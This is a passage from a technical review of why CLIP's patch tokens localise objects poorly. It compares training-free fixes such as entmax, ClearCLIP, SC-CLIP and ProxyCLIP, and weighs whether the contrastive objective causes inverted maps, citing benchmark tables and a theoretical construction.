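The brackets with the plus sign turn negative numbers into zero, and t is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. As α approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax. With α = 2, the easiest case to calculate, scores of 2, 1.5 and 0 give a threshold of 1.25 and weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas softmax gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. A single weight of 0.08 is harmless, but a hundred unrelated patches with small weights can together outweigh a few related ones.

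Most of the study's results use α = 1.2, in the last layer only. The scores below are mIoU on VOC, and the block keeps its residual connection and MLP throughout:

| Attention | ViT-B/16, softmax | ViT-B/16, entmax | ViT-L/14, softmax | ViT-L/14, entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key (original) | 13.35 | 23.25 | 6.48 | 12.64 |
| Query-query | 33.21 | 42.58 | 6.11 | 17.52 |
| Key-key | 21.33 | 30.08 | 5.02 | 9.69 |
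| Value-value | 45.27 | 42.52 | 24.55 | 30.92 |
| Average of the three self-correlations | 40.25 | 42.60 | 8.74 | 19.83 |

Entmax improves every pattern except value-value attention on ViT-B/16, which gets worse on Pascal Context and ADE20K. To explain this exception, Zohra and colleagues measured how much of the attention from an object's patches goes to patches of other classes. They report that entmax helps in proportion to this share. On ViT-B/16, value-value attention already stays mostly within the object's class, so entmax's threshold removes useful weights. This was the only case in which entmax reduced attention between different patches of the same class rather than increasing it.

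The gain from entmax doesn't seem strictly proportional to how spread out the attention is. On ViT-L/14, entmax adds 6.2 points to the original attention and 6.4 to value-value attention, even though value-value is the more concentrated pattern according to the paper. A control experiment at a lower resolution better supports the general idea, because it shows that the benefit depends on which weights are removed. Zeroing the same number of weights at random left the original attention's VOC score on ViT-B/16 at 13.4, while sharpening the softmax raised it to 19.4 and entmax raised it to 21.8.

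The segmentation paper *CorrCLIPv2* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Its breakdown analysis finds that attention between patches of different classes acts mainly as noise. That noise is a smaller problem once patches attend to similar ones, since adding the true outlines then gained less than a point in the test by Shao and colleagues. Removing weak attention weights with entmax also can't correct strong ones that point to the wrong place. On ViT-B/16, entmax raised the ADE20K score only from 1.74 to 2.16 with the original attention, but from 5.69 to 12.90 with query-query attention.

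Zohra and colleagues also tested whether the tokens distinguish attributes such as colour or material. They averaged the tokens inside an object's true box and compared the result with one correct caption and ten others, each with a single attribute changed. Guessing would be right 9.1 per cent of the time. On ViT-B/16, the original attention picked the correct caption in 4.4 per cent of cases, query-query attention in 10.0 per cent and query-query attention with entmax in 17.5 per cent. Entmax also raised the accuracy of value-value attention from 18.4 to 19.7 per cent, so it harms value-value attention only in segmentation. The best result is still only about twice as good as guessing, although the box already gives the object's location.

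### Better attention is not enough on the larger model

The original attention weights are probably not the whole cause of CLIP's failure, because replacing them did little to help ViT-L/14. With softmax, query-query attention scored 6.11 on VOC and key-key attention scored 5.02, both below the original 6.48. On Pascal Context and ADE20K, query-query attention was better than the original by about half a point at most.

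In the dog example, the corrected update for the dog's head was (3.9, 0.1). If the token's earlier state were (0, 6), adding the update would give (3.9, 6.1), and the readout would still be "grass". The MLP then changes the token again.

Attention still matters on this model, since value-value attention reached 24.55 in the same block. Other implementations of self-correlation attention also do much better. GEM scored 44.6 on VOC with ViT-L/14. In a test that follows GEM's evaluation procedure, the average of the same three comparisons scored only 8.74 in the unmodified block. GEM normalises the vectors and repeats the comparison, but it also builds a separate path without MLPs. For SCLIP, Hajimiri and colleagues report 45.4 with ViT-L/14 after smoothing the predicted regions, down from 61.7 with ViT-B/16.

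The clearest evidence for a second cause is that localisation improves even when the attention is unchanged. Zohra and colleagues kept the original query-key weights but removed the last block's residual connection and MLP, and the VOC score of ViT-L/14 rose from 6.48 to 33.98. None of the new attention patterns scored that high with the residual connection and MLP still in place.

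## Is the recovered localisation CLIP's own?

A change to CLIP's last block can improve its maps for two reasons. The tokens may already hold the right content, which the original block obscures, or the new method may add spatial information from elsewhere, such as the assumption that neighbouring patches match or outlines from a second model. Deleting parts of the block is the cleanest way to tell these apart, because a deletion can't add information.

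### Deleting the residual connection and the MLP

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ClearCLIP*, separated the two vectors that the last attention layer adds together for each patch:

$$X_{\mathrm{sum}}=X_{\mathrm{res}}+X_{\mathrm{attn}}$$

The residual connection carries the block's incoming token, X_res, past the attention layer and adds it to that layer's output, X_attn. On COCO-Stuff with ViT-B/16, the patch-text readout scored 4.4 per cent mIoU on the sum, 11.6 on the attention output alone, and close to zero on the incoming tokens alone. Lan and colleagues concluded that most of the noise in CLIP's maps comes from the residual connection. Their method, ClearCLIP, removes the residual connection and the MLP, and uses query-query attention.

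These are the average scores for ViT-B/16 over five benchmarks without a background class:

| Attention weights | Residual connection and MLP kept | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key (original) | 12.6 | 27.6 |
| Query-query | 27.3 | 37.5 |

Either change alone gains about 15 points, and the two together gain 25. With query-query attention, deleting only the residual connection raises the average from 27.3 to 33.7, while deleting only the MLP lowers it to 25.9. The MLP does more harm once the residual connection is gone, probably because its input is then unlike anything it processed in training. On ViT-L/14, the full method raises the average from 5.4 to 34.5.

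Lan and colleagues attribute the loss of spatial correspondence to a few very large values that most patch tokens share. In CLIP's residual stream, the largest values grow with depth, and in the last layer they are nearly 90 times as large as in the early layers. In DINO, a model trained on images without captions, the largest values stay roughly constant. A large shared value makes different tokens look alike. The vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0, but (100, 4, 0) and (100, 0, 4) have a similarity of 0.998.

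These statistics don't prove that the large numbers damage the maps, since the final projection could discard them. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Lan and colleagues removed the 70 per cent of the residual's components with the highest average values. The average score over eight benchmarks was 38.1, the same as without any residual. It was also 38.1 when they kept every component but normalised the residual, which made it much smaller. The residual therefore seems to damage the maps mainly because its values are large.

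This may also explain part of SCLIP's success. SCLIP adds two sets of attention weights together, and Lan and colleagues point out that this roughly doubles the attention output relative to the residual. When they multiplied the attention output by larger and larger constants, segmentation improved with every type of attention they tried.

Deleting the residual connection doesn't discard what the first eleven blocks computed, because the attention layer calculates its value vectors from the same incoming tokens.

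### Reading the last block part by part

*TraceCLIP* applied its COCO tests at several points in the last block. Region accuracy is the share of objects classified correctly from the average of the vectors inside the true box. Pointing accuracy is the share of objects whose best-matching patch lies inside the box. The inside-outside gap is the average match inside the box minus the average outside it.

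| Vector | Region accuracy, ViT-B/16 (%) | Pointing accuracy, ViT-B/16 (%) | Inside-outside gap, ViT-B/16 | Region accuracy, ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block input | 5.2 | 15.7 | −0.013 | 0.9 |
| Attention output | 35.7 | 48.9 | 0.091 | 37.9 |
| Attention output plus residual | 15.1 | 19.2 | −0.043 | 9.9 |
| MLP output | 0.4 | 26.2 | 0.002 | 3.2 |
| Final output | 11.3 | 19.9 | −0.042 | 8.7 |
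| Final output, MLP part averaged over patches | 10.6 | 18.1 | −0.046 | 8.7 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced the MLP's output at each patch with its mean over all patches. The scores hardly changed, so differences between patches in the MLP's output are not the main cause of the loss. Most of it occurs earlier, when the block adds the residual.

The residual also inverts the map, changing the gap from 0.091 to −0.043. Large values shared across patches don't fully explain this. Adding the same vector to every patch changes all their dot products with a name by the same amount, so it can't change their order. Dividing by each token's length to get cosine similarity might change the order, or the residual could also contain a misleading component that differs between patches. Replacing the residual with its mean over patches, as *TraceCLIP* did with the MLP output, would help distinguish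 these explanations.

The low score for the last block's input is weak evidence that the content is missing, because training fitted the final projection to class tokens that had already passed through that block. The ViT-L/14 score suggests a mismatch between the projection and the block's input, since the readout was right only 0.9 per cent of the time, below the 1.25 per cent expected from uniform random guessing among COCO's 80 object categories. The readout might, for example, give nearly every region the same few wrong names even if the tokens differ.

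An experiment by Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, supports this objection. They summed the tokens from several middle layers and added the result to the last block's output, which lowered the average mIoU over five benchmarks from 39.6 to 9.8. When they passed the same sum through the last block before adding it, the average rose to 41.2. The middle-layer tokens contained useful information, but it helped only after the last block had transformed it.

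### How much is in a single token?

The attention output mixes patches, so its good scores don't show which token held the content. A patch's own value vector is more informative here, because it depends on no other token entering the block. *TraceCLIP* compared three readouts of ViT-B/16 on the five benchmarks without a background class:

| Readout | Average mIoU |
|---|---|
| Final patch token | 11.9 |
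| Patch's own value vector | 26.3 |
| Value vectors mixed by query-query similarity | 37.5 |

More than half of the total gain, 14.4 of 25.6 points, comes without mixing any patches in the last block. Individual deep tokens therefore contain a good deal of information about the categories at their positions.

The value vectors did much worse in *TraceCLIP*'s test on COCO boxes, with a region accuracy of 8.4 per cent. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The test may have left out the attention layer's output matrix, since the paper describes only merging the heads and projecting the result into the space shared with text.

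Lan and colleagues provide a second measurement. MaskCLIP, which gives each patch only its own value vector, averaged 28.0 with ViT-B/16 but 13.7 with ViT-L/14. After they deleted the residual connection and the MLP, both models scored about 29. Single tokens in the larger model seem as useful for naming as those in the smaller one, so its much lower score with the residual in place is weak evidence of what the tokens contain.

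### Using similarities from CLIP's earlier layers

Several methods mix the last layer's value vectors using weights from earlier in the network. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *ResCLIP*, average the original query-key attention of several earlier layers and combine it with self-correlation attention A_self in the last layer:

$$A=(1-\lambda)\,A_{\mathrm{self}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=s}^{e}A^{(i)}_{qk}$$

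Here s and e are the first and last of the N layers used, and λ = 0.5 worked best. ResCLIP also has a second component, which produces a segmentation and then increases the attention between patches that received the same label. The table gives the average mIoU over eight benchmarks when Yang and colleagues added each component to an existing method:

| Existing method | Alone | With earlier attention | With labels fed back | With both |
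|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.5 |
| ClearCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| NACLIP, ViT-B/16 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.4 |
| SCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 26.2 | 36.7 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| ClearCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 34.9 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| NACLIP, ViT-L/14 | 36.5 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 39.1 |

On ViT-B/16, earlier attention adds 1.2 to 2.3 points. The two components together always add less than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they correct many of the same patches. SCLIP's gain of 10.5 points on ViT-L/14 is hard to interpret, because Lan and colleagues got a similar gain of 11.1 points on the five benchmarks without a background class just by deleting SCLIP's residual connection and MLP.

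On VOC20, layers 6 to 9 gave the best score, 86.0, while layers 8 to 11 gave 85.8 and layer 1 alone gave 81.1. On COCO-Object, the choice of layers changed the score by at most one point. The result for layers 8 to 11 is surprising, because Shao and colleagues found that attention in layers 9 and 11 concentrates on a few global patches. The remaining attention weights evidently still reflect which patches belong together.

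SC-CLIP, a method by Bai and colleagues, compares the tokens of a middle layer instead of reusing attention weights. They first ran the same kind of similarity test as Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, on 2,000 ADE20K images. The AUC was 0.76 for a middle layer of CLIP, 0.77 for DINO and 0.66 for CLIP's last layer. CLIP's middle layer therefore did about as well on this test as DINO, which is well known for its spatial features.

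SC-CLIP starts from SCLIP's attention without the residual connection and MLP, which averaged 36.7 over five benchmarks, and makes four changes:

1. It finds about ten outlier tokens among those entering the last block and replaces each with the mean of its neighbours. This raised the average to 37.9.
2. It adds middle-layer similarities to the last layer's attention weights, for 38.8.
3. It averages the tokens before and after the last block, again weighted by middle-layer similarity, for 39.6.
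4. It runs the last block a second time on the summed middle-layer tokens and adds the result, for 41.2.

Only the first change relies on an assumption from outside the model, that neighbouring patches usually show similar things. It also does little to explain why CLIP localises poorly in general. Bai and colleagues found no such outliers in three CLIP ResNets, yet these models averaged only 17 to 18.5 per cent on the study's benchmarks.

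In the third step, averaging the last block's output using DINO's similarities raised the mean score over four benchmarks from 37.4 to 39.8, while using similarities from CLIP's layer 4 raised it to 39.5. Averaging the tokens both before and after the last block, using CLIP's layers 9 and 4, also gave 39.8. On this test, CLIP's own middle layers can replace DINO.

The result depends on which patches are averaged. Bai and colleagues normally ignored similarities below 0.4. When they lowered this threshold to 0.1, the average score fell to 34.8, which is worse than not averaging patches at all.

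### Feeding CLIP's predictions back

A second source of patch similarities is the text comparison itself. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, first calculate how well each patch matches every name in the list. They repeat this with uniform attention and subtract the result, to isolate the effect of the attention weights. A softmax turns the difference into a probability distribution y_p over the names for each patch p. The similarity of two patches is

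$$s_{pj}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{KL}(y_p\,\|\,y_j)}$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Chi and colleagues keep only each patch's strongest similarities, combine them with the original attention weights and run the last layer again.

| Existing method | ViT-B/16, before | ViT-B/16, after | ViT-L/14, before | ViT-L/14, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
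| MaskCLIP | 27.9 | 35.8 | 13.9 | 32.6 |
| SCLIP | 38.2 | 40.6 | 29.0 | 35.0 |
| ClearCLIP | 38.1 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 35.2 |

The feedback helps MaskCLIP most, which makes sense because it doesn't mix patches. ClearCLIP already mixes similar patches and gains less than a point. Repeating the feedback brought no further improvement.

All of this information comes from CLIP, but some of it comes from the text encoder. The similarity of two patches therefore depends on the list of names. If the list contains "cat" and "grass", the patches on a cat's ear and paw can both match "cat" and attend to each other. Adding "ear" and "paw" to the list could separate them, even though the image tokens would not change. *TraceCLIP* also feeds labels back, but derives them from what each patch contributes to the class token. Feeding them back raised its average from 37.5 to 39.8.

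### Borrowing similarities from another model

ProxyCLIP takes its attention weights from a second vision model and applies them to CLIP's value vectors. Chi and colleagues tested it with several models, and also tested CLIP's own attention weights in the same code. The averages below cover eight benchmarks and don't include their feedback step:

| Source of the attention weights | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
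|---|---|---|
| CLIP, query-key | 26.7 | 27.7 |
| CLIP, query-query | 38.7 | 35.5 |
| CLIP, key-key | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| CLIP, value-value | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| SAM, a segmentation model | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| DINOv2 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| DINO | 42.3 | 42.9 |

The best outside model beats CLIP's best weights by 3.6 points on ViT-B/16 and 7.4 on ViT-L/14. Some of DINO's advantage may come from its finer grid, since the DINO version used here has patches of 8 by 8 pixels and the others use patches of 14 or 16. MAE does no better than query-query attention on ViT-B/16, so adding a second model doesn't always help.

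In tests by Bai and colleagues, unmodified CLIP with ViT-B/16 averaged 14.4 over the same eight benchmarks. Most of the improvement to about 40 is therefore possible without a second model. ProxyCLIP, using a DINO model with 16-pixel patches, scored 40.1 on ViT-B/16 and 41.7 on ViT-L/14 in those tests, while SC-CLIP scored 43.9 and 45.2 using only CLIP.

CorrCLIP also uses outside information, namely masks that limit which patches can attend to each other. In the test by Shao and colleagues, even the true outlines added less than a point, whereas ProxyCLIP gained several points from imperfect boundaries in other tests. These gains are hard to compare because the benchmarks differ. The true outlines also only blocked attention between regions, and the weights within each region still came from CLIP. DINO can change those weights too, for example by connecting a cat's eyes more strongly to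 its fur.

Boundaries can't correct a wrong name either, as the region accuracies in *TraceCLIP*'s test show.

### Better segmentation from unchanged tokens

Suppose a dog covers nine patches, and each token gives the right label with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A majority vote among the nine is right with probability 0.90. If every patch takes the winning label, the segmentation improves a great deal, but no token contains more information about its own patch than before.

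The vote would also be the same if someone shuffled the nine tokens within the dog. For a region R in which every patch attends equally to all the others and to nothing outside, the attention update is

$$u_p=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R}v_jW_o\qquad\text{for every }p\text{ in }R$$

This doesn't depend on which token is at which position in R. If a second model supplied the dog's outline, CLIP could produce a perfect mask even if the token at the dog's ear encoded its tail. But shuffling tokens between the dog and the grass would spoil the mask. So ProxyCLIP's scores are evidence that CLIP's tokens mostly stay within the right region, but they don't show that the tokens keep their places inside it.

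Self-correlation attention provides somewhat stronger evidence, because its weights come from the tokens that enter the last block. Shuffling those tokens over the whole image would also shuffle the predicted regions, and the score would fall sharply. The deep tokens must therefore still contain the outlines of the regions, at least roughly. ResCLIP and SC-CLIP take some of their weights from earlier layers, so their extra gains show that the outlines are clearer there. Those weights could also hide any displacement within a region that happens later in the network. When CLIP's first predictions are fed back to refine the grouping, the gain shows that they were good enough to improve it.

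This smoothing can't inflate the score of a patch's own value vector, so the averages of 26 to 29 per cent are the best evidence here about single tokens. But those scores don't show that a token describes its own pixels, because earlier attention layers have already mixed it with other tokens.

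## Does the training objective cause the mismatch?

CLIP's deep tokens hold more information about what is where than the patch-text readout recovers. The usual explanation for this mismatch is that training compares only one vector per image with text, so no patch has its own target. Li and colleagues, for example, partly attribute inverted maps to this lack of local supervision. Schaffer and colleagues argue that there was never a good reason to expect a patch token to match the name of what it covers, because a model can do its training task perfectly well with or without that match.

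In both accounts, the loss leaves the patch tokens largely unconstrained. Neither account alone explains why CLIP's maps are nearly always inverted, when they could just as well have been correct, flat or mixed.

### The training signal for a single patch

In the last block, an attention head's update to the class token is (Σ a_j v_j)W_o, where a_j is the class token's weight on patch j. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to this update, the gradient for the patch's value vector is

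$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial v_j}=a_j\,g\,W_o^{\top}$$

Only the attention weight a_j differs between patches. Training therefore pushes the value vectors of flamingo patches and of the water patches around them in the same direction, the one that would make the whole image match its caption better. If the class token gives a water patch a weight of 0.05 and a flamingo patch 0.005, the push on the water patch is ten times as strong. The keys get a different gradient, which raises the attention on patches whose value vectors lower the loss more than average.

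*CLIP Tricks You* (2026), a paper on speeding up vision-language models, uses these unequal gradients to explain inverted maps. Its photographs come from RefCOCO, a dataset in which a phrase refers to one object, and CLIP ViT-L/14 produces 576 patch tokens for each image. Ranked by similarity to the phrase, the object's own tokens cluster near the bottom, and they rank almost as low by similarity to the class token. The paper argues that the object's tokens get weaker gradients during training, so they stay less similar to the global vectors and keep more local detail.

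This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that CLIP's class token attends mostly to a few global patches and hardly at all to the object. But the network computes each patch token afresh for every image, using matrices that all patches share, so there is no stored token for training to neglect. Weak gradients on objects could matter only if the shared matrices adapted mainly to the kinds of patch that get most of the attention, such as plain background. That is possible, but *CLIP Tricks You* infers it from the final similarities and does not track the gradients during training.

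### Classifiers have no local target either

Ordinary image classifiers are a good test of the usual explanation because most of them also train only the class token. Schaffer and colleagues tested 17 such classifiers. In 13 of them, the object's patches usually match the correct class better than the background does, and in the other four, the maps are inverted. So the lack of a local target is compatible with either result.

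The four exceptions are two models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation and the two smaller DeiT models. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM, unrelated to the segmentation model of the same name) optimises for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. DeiT is a recipe for training vision transformers on ImageNet without extra data. The table compares these four models with classifiers of similar size trained on the same ImageNet labels with a more common recipe. A is again the share of images in which the object scores higher than the background, measured at the second-to-last block.

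| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, common recipe | 91.9 | 98.7 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware | 92.4 | 6.4 |
| ViT-B/32, common recipe | 87.3 | 97.7 |
| ViT-B/32, sharpness-aware | 89.1 | 14.4 |
| ViT-S/16, common recipe | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 90.6 | 1.4 |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | 78.9 | 4.1 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.6 | 92.2 |

The small DeiT and the small ViT are about equally accurate, yet their maps are almost perfect opposites. In all three direct pairs, the inverted model is slightly more accurate, so inversion is not a sign of a poor classifier. The DeiT recipe doesn't always produce inversion, since the largest DeiT has aligned maps. The recipes differ in several ways at once, so the table doesn't show whether sharpness-aware minimisation itself causes the inversion.

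In DeiT-S, the cosine similarity between a patch token and the weights of the correct class averages −0.02 in the background and −0.23 on the object. The object's tokens therefore point away from the correct class on average, and the background tokens don't point towards it, as they might if attention had moved the object's content there. In the sharpness-aware ViT-B/16, the two averages are much closer, at −0.30 and −0.35. A component shared by all patches could shift both figures, so this is only suggestive, but DeiT-S looks more like the case of α = −1 in the strip of three patches than like displaced content.

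DINOv2 tests this explanation because its training includes a separate loss for the patch tokens. Most DINOv2 models have aligned maps, but the large model's maps don't consistently favour either the object or the background. So a patch loss doesn't guarantee an aligned map. DINOv2's patch loss may be the wrong kind, though, since it doesn't involve class names.

The large DINOv2 model's maps also differ by class. At the second-to-last layer, they are inverted for animals but neither inverted nor aligned for other objects. At the last layer, the maps for animals are neither inverted nor aligned, while those for other objects are aligned. It is hard to explain by the training objective alone why the same weights produce several kinds of map.

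### Replacing the contrastive loss

All 41 contrastive image-text models in the comparison are inverted, compared with four of the 25 classifiers. The 41 results are not independent, since 29 of the models come from one project and share most of their training recipe, but the difference is still large enough to make the contrastive loss an obvious possible cause. In CLIP's loss, the softmax makes the loss for each image depend on every caption in the batch, because the probabilities assigned to the captions must sum to one.

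SigLIP is a variant of CLIP without that competition. It treats each pair of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log\sigma\!\big(z_{ij}(s_{ij}/\tau+b)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, z_ij is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, s_ij is the cosine similarity, and b is a learned offset. The published SigLIP encoders have no class token, so one can't apply the final readout to their patch tokens in the same way. Schaffer and colleagues therefore trained their own SigLIP with a class token. They used OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 architecture and text encoder, and trained for 32 epochs on LAION-400M (400 million image-text pairs).

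This model classified ImageNet photographs with 57.5 per cent accuracy without training on the labels. Its maps were also inverted, with A at 22.5 per cent at the second-to-last block and 14.6 per cent at the last, so inversion does not require the softmax.

The sigmoid loss may still make inversion stronger. The OpenCLIP model with the same architecture, the same data and about the same amount of training has an A of only 5.7 per cent, and no other contrastive model reaches SigLIP's 22.5 per cent. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the SigLIP run also used its own optimiser settings, and there was only one such run. Both losses compare a single image vector with captions from the web, so the experiment doesn't show whether captions, web photographs or something else that CLIP and SigLIP share causes the inversion.

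### Small transformers trained on noise

To separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, Schaffer and colleagues trained several hundred small vision transformers on synthetic images. Each image is 20 by 20 pixels of random noise, with an 8-by-8-pixel "object" at a random position. The models have 12 layers and 24-dimensional tokens, and they divide each image into a 10-by-10 grid of 2-by-2-pixel patches.

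For the classifiers, each of 10 or 20 classes has its own average object, and every example varies around that average. For the contrastive models, a hidden random vector w generates both the object's pixels x and a list of 16 numbers y, which takes the place of a caption:

$$x=\alpha_x w+\varepsilon_x,\qquad y=\alpha_y Vw+\varepsilon_y$$

The matrix V is fixed and the ε terms are noise. A small second network encodes y, and the usual contrastive loss trains the two networks together.

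The most important setting turned out to be the object-to-background-noise ratio. It compares how much a typical pixel value varies in the object and in the background:

$$\mathrm{OBNR}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)/\dim(x)}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(n)/\dim(n)}}$$

where n is the background noise. At a ratio of 1, object and background vary equally and are hardest to tell apart. With other settings varied as well, there were 66 configurations for classifiers and 81 for contrastive models, and the researchers trained each of them from three random starting points. Eleven of the contrastive runs failed to converge and do not count in the results. The typical outcomes were as follows:

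| Object compared with background | Classifiers | Contrastive models |
|---|---|---|
| Varies much less (low ratio) | Aligned | Inverted |
| Varies about equally (ratio near 1) | Neither | Aligned |
| Varies much more (high ratio) | Inverted | Inverted |

The effects of the objective and the data depend on each other. Making the classes more irregular or the contrastive models shallower did not change the pattern. Failed training did not cause the inversion, since nearly all classifiers at very high or very low ratios reached close to 100 per cent accuracy.

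These are only tendencies. In one contrastive configuration, three runs differed only in their random seed, yet one ended with aligned maps, one with inverted maps and one in between. In another configuration, where the object varied five times as much as the background, two runs followed the usual tendency towards inversion and the third became aligned.

Maps can be inverted without any correlation between background and object. The synthetic background is noise that is independent of the object, yet many of these models still have inverted maps. In real photographs, water makes a flamingo more likely, so a patch of water might match "flamingo" for that reason. Such correlations may add to the inversion in CLIP.

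The effect of the ratio is harder to extend to real models. Objects and backgrounds in photographs probably differ less in contrast than at the extremes of this experiment. If their ratio is near 1, the synthetic results predict aligned maps for contrastive models and no clear pattern for classifiers. But real contrastive models have inverted maps, and most real classifiers have strongly aligned ones. Either pixel variance is the wrong way to compare photographs with these images, or other properties of real data matter more. The experiments show that data can change the kind of map, but not which properties of CLIP's data do so.

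### How one classifier can have opposite maps

The strip of three patches is a simplified version of a theorem by Schaffer and colleagues that shows why the loss can't prevent inversion. The theorem represents an image as a list of N numbers, z_1 to z_N. One number, at a random position, is the object. For an object of class i, this number follows a normal distribution with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. The other numbers are background, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The task is to name the object's class.

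1. For each position n and class i, calculate the evidence

$$E_{i,n}=\exp\!\left[\frac12\left(\frac{z_n}{\sigma}\right)^{2}-\frac12\left(\frac{z_n-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Up to a constant, this is how many times likelier the value is as an object of class i than as background.

2. Because the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence from all positions. With v_i as this sum, the score for class i is log v_i + β_i, where β_i depends only on how common the class is and how widely its values spread.

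3. Let each patch token start as the number 1 followed by its evidence for every class. The class token starts as 1 followed by zeros.

4. Let the queries and keys use only the leading 1. All attention scores are then equal, and each of the N + 1 tokens gets a weight of 1/(N + 1). The value matrix multiplies every token by (N + 1)α, so attention adds α times the sum of all tokens to each token.

5. The class token now holds αv_i for class i. The output layer divides by α, takes the logarithm and adds β_i, which gives exactly the best possible score. The value of α cancels out.

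6. Applying the same output layer to patch n gives

$$S_{i,n}=\log\!\left(v_i+\frac{E_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right)+\beta_i$$

The sum v_i is the same for every patch, so only the last fraction differs between patches. More evidence raises a patch's score if α is positive and lowers it if α is negative. As α moves away from zero in either direction, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the map becomes flat.

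The theorem excludes values of α between −1 and 0 because they can require the logarithm of a negative number. Suppose the object has evidence of 8 and two background positions have 1 each, so v is 10. With α = −1, the object's score is log 2 and the score of each background position is log 9. With α = −0.5, the object's score would be the logarithm of −6, which is undefined. Schaffer and colleagues show that an output layer without the logarithm chooses the same classes and gives inverted maps for every negative α, but its predicted probabilities are no longer exact.

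The result holds only on average, because in some images a background value happens to look more like the class than the object does. Given any two values, one for the object and one for a background position, the object is more likely to have the one with more evidence for the class. Swapping the values reverses the sign of the difference between the object's score and the background's score but leaves its size unchanged. The average difference over both arrangements, weighted by their probabilities, therefore has the same sign as α.

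The theorem makes the usual explanation more precise by showing that, without a local target, even perfect training can end in an inverted map. The inverted version of this model also classifies exactly as well as the aligned one, which supports the objection to treating inversion as damage.

However, the construction differs greatly from CLIP. It has one block, attention that ignores the image, and at least one number per class in every token, whereas ViT-B/16 has to fit an open-ended list of names into 512 numbers. The loss also does not act on the patch tokens that the construction reads out, though real models nearly always show the same kind of map one block earlier, where the loss does act on the tokens.

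None of the 41 contrastive models has aligned maps, though one would expect a fair number to if nothing in training favoured either sign of α. Something in the architecture, the optimisation or the data must therefore favour inversion, but neither the theorem nor the synthetic experiments show what it is.

### What a single image vector can represent

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) study how the geometry of CLIP's shared space limits the model. They claim to prove that if images and texts are vectors of length 1 compared by cosine similarity, the space cannot do any two of these four things at once: represent which objects are present, bind attributes to the right objects, represent location and spatial relations, and represent negation.

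Kang and colleagues consider images with two objects. The vector for such an image should be similar to the vectors for both objects and dissimilar to all others, which they write as a maximisation problem. If there are many object vectors pointing in random directions, their sum roughly cancels, and the best vector for the pair is the sum of the two single vectors, rescaled to length 1. This sum is the same in either order, so it doesn't show which object is on the left. If attributes add up in the same way, a red cube beside a blue ball gets the same vector as a blue cube beside a red ball.

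Going from "similar to both" to "exactly the sum" is a strong step, because the stated condition requires only that the image match the names of its objects better than other names. A vector slightly different from the sum would still satisfy this condition, and the difference could encode how the objects are arranged. The lemma shows that the vector that best represents the list of objects omits their layout, but it doesn't show that every usable vector must.

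Schaffer and colleagues cite this work as a geometric analysis of CLIP's misaligned patches, but the four conditions apply to the vector for a whole image. The conditions help explain why training on captions might do little to make the class token encode layout. They don't imply that patch tokens must stop corresponding to their locations in the image, or that a patch on an object should match the object's name less well than a background patch does.

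Kang and colleagues' remedy even relies on the patch tokens. They compute the similarity between every patch and every word token of the caption, and train a small convolutional network to turn the resulting grid into a single score. They report consistent gains over CLIP-like models on a range of benchmarks. The gains suggest that the grid contains useful spatial information, but they don't rule out inverted maps, because a trained network can learn to reverse a sign.

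### Giving the patches a target

If the lack of a local target is at least part of the problem, adding one should help. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeCLIP*, do this by fine-tuning CLIP without any labels. They cut an image into regions, run the original CLIP on each region as if it were a separate picture, and keep the resulting image vectors f^t. The model in training gets the whole image. It pools its patch outputs within each region into one vector f^s, and the loss pulls the two together:

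$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{content}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\cos(f_i^{t},f_i^{s})\big)$$

The idea is that CLIP classifies an object more accurately from a crop than from the same region of a larger image, so the crop's class token can serve as a training target for the region's patch tokens.

This target improves naming but does little for outlines, so the method adds a second one. The similarities between patches should match those in a vision model with good spatial features, such as DINO. When both losses acted on the same output vectors, they interfered with each other. DeCLIP therefore trains them on separate parts of the last block. The queries learn which patches belong together, and the layer's output learns what is in them:

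$$X_{\mathrm{context}}=Q,\qquad X_{\mathrm{content}}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QQ^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V\,W_o$$

This is query-query attention without the residual connection, as in ClearCLIP. The first score below is the accuracy of naming COCO regions that are countable objects, and the second is the accuracy for materials such as grass and sky. The last two are segmentation scores in mIoU.

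| Training targets for the patches | Objects | Materials | Context59 | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 69.5 | 44.6 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
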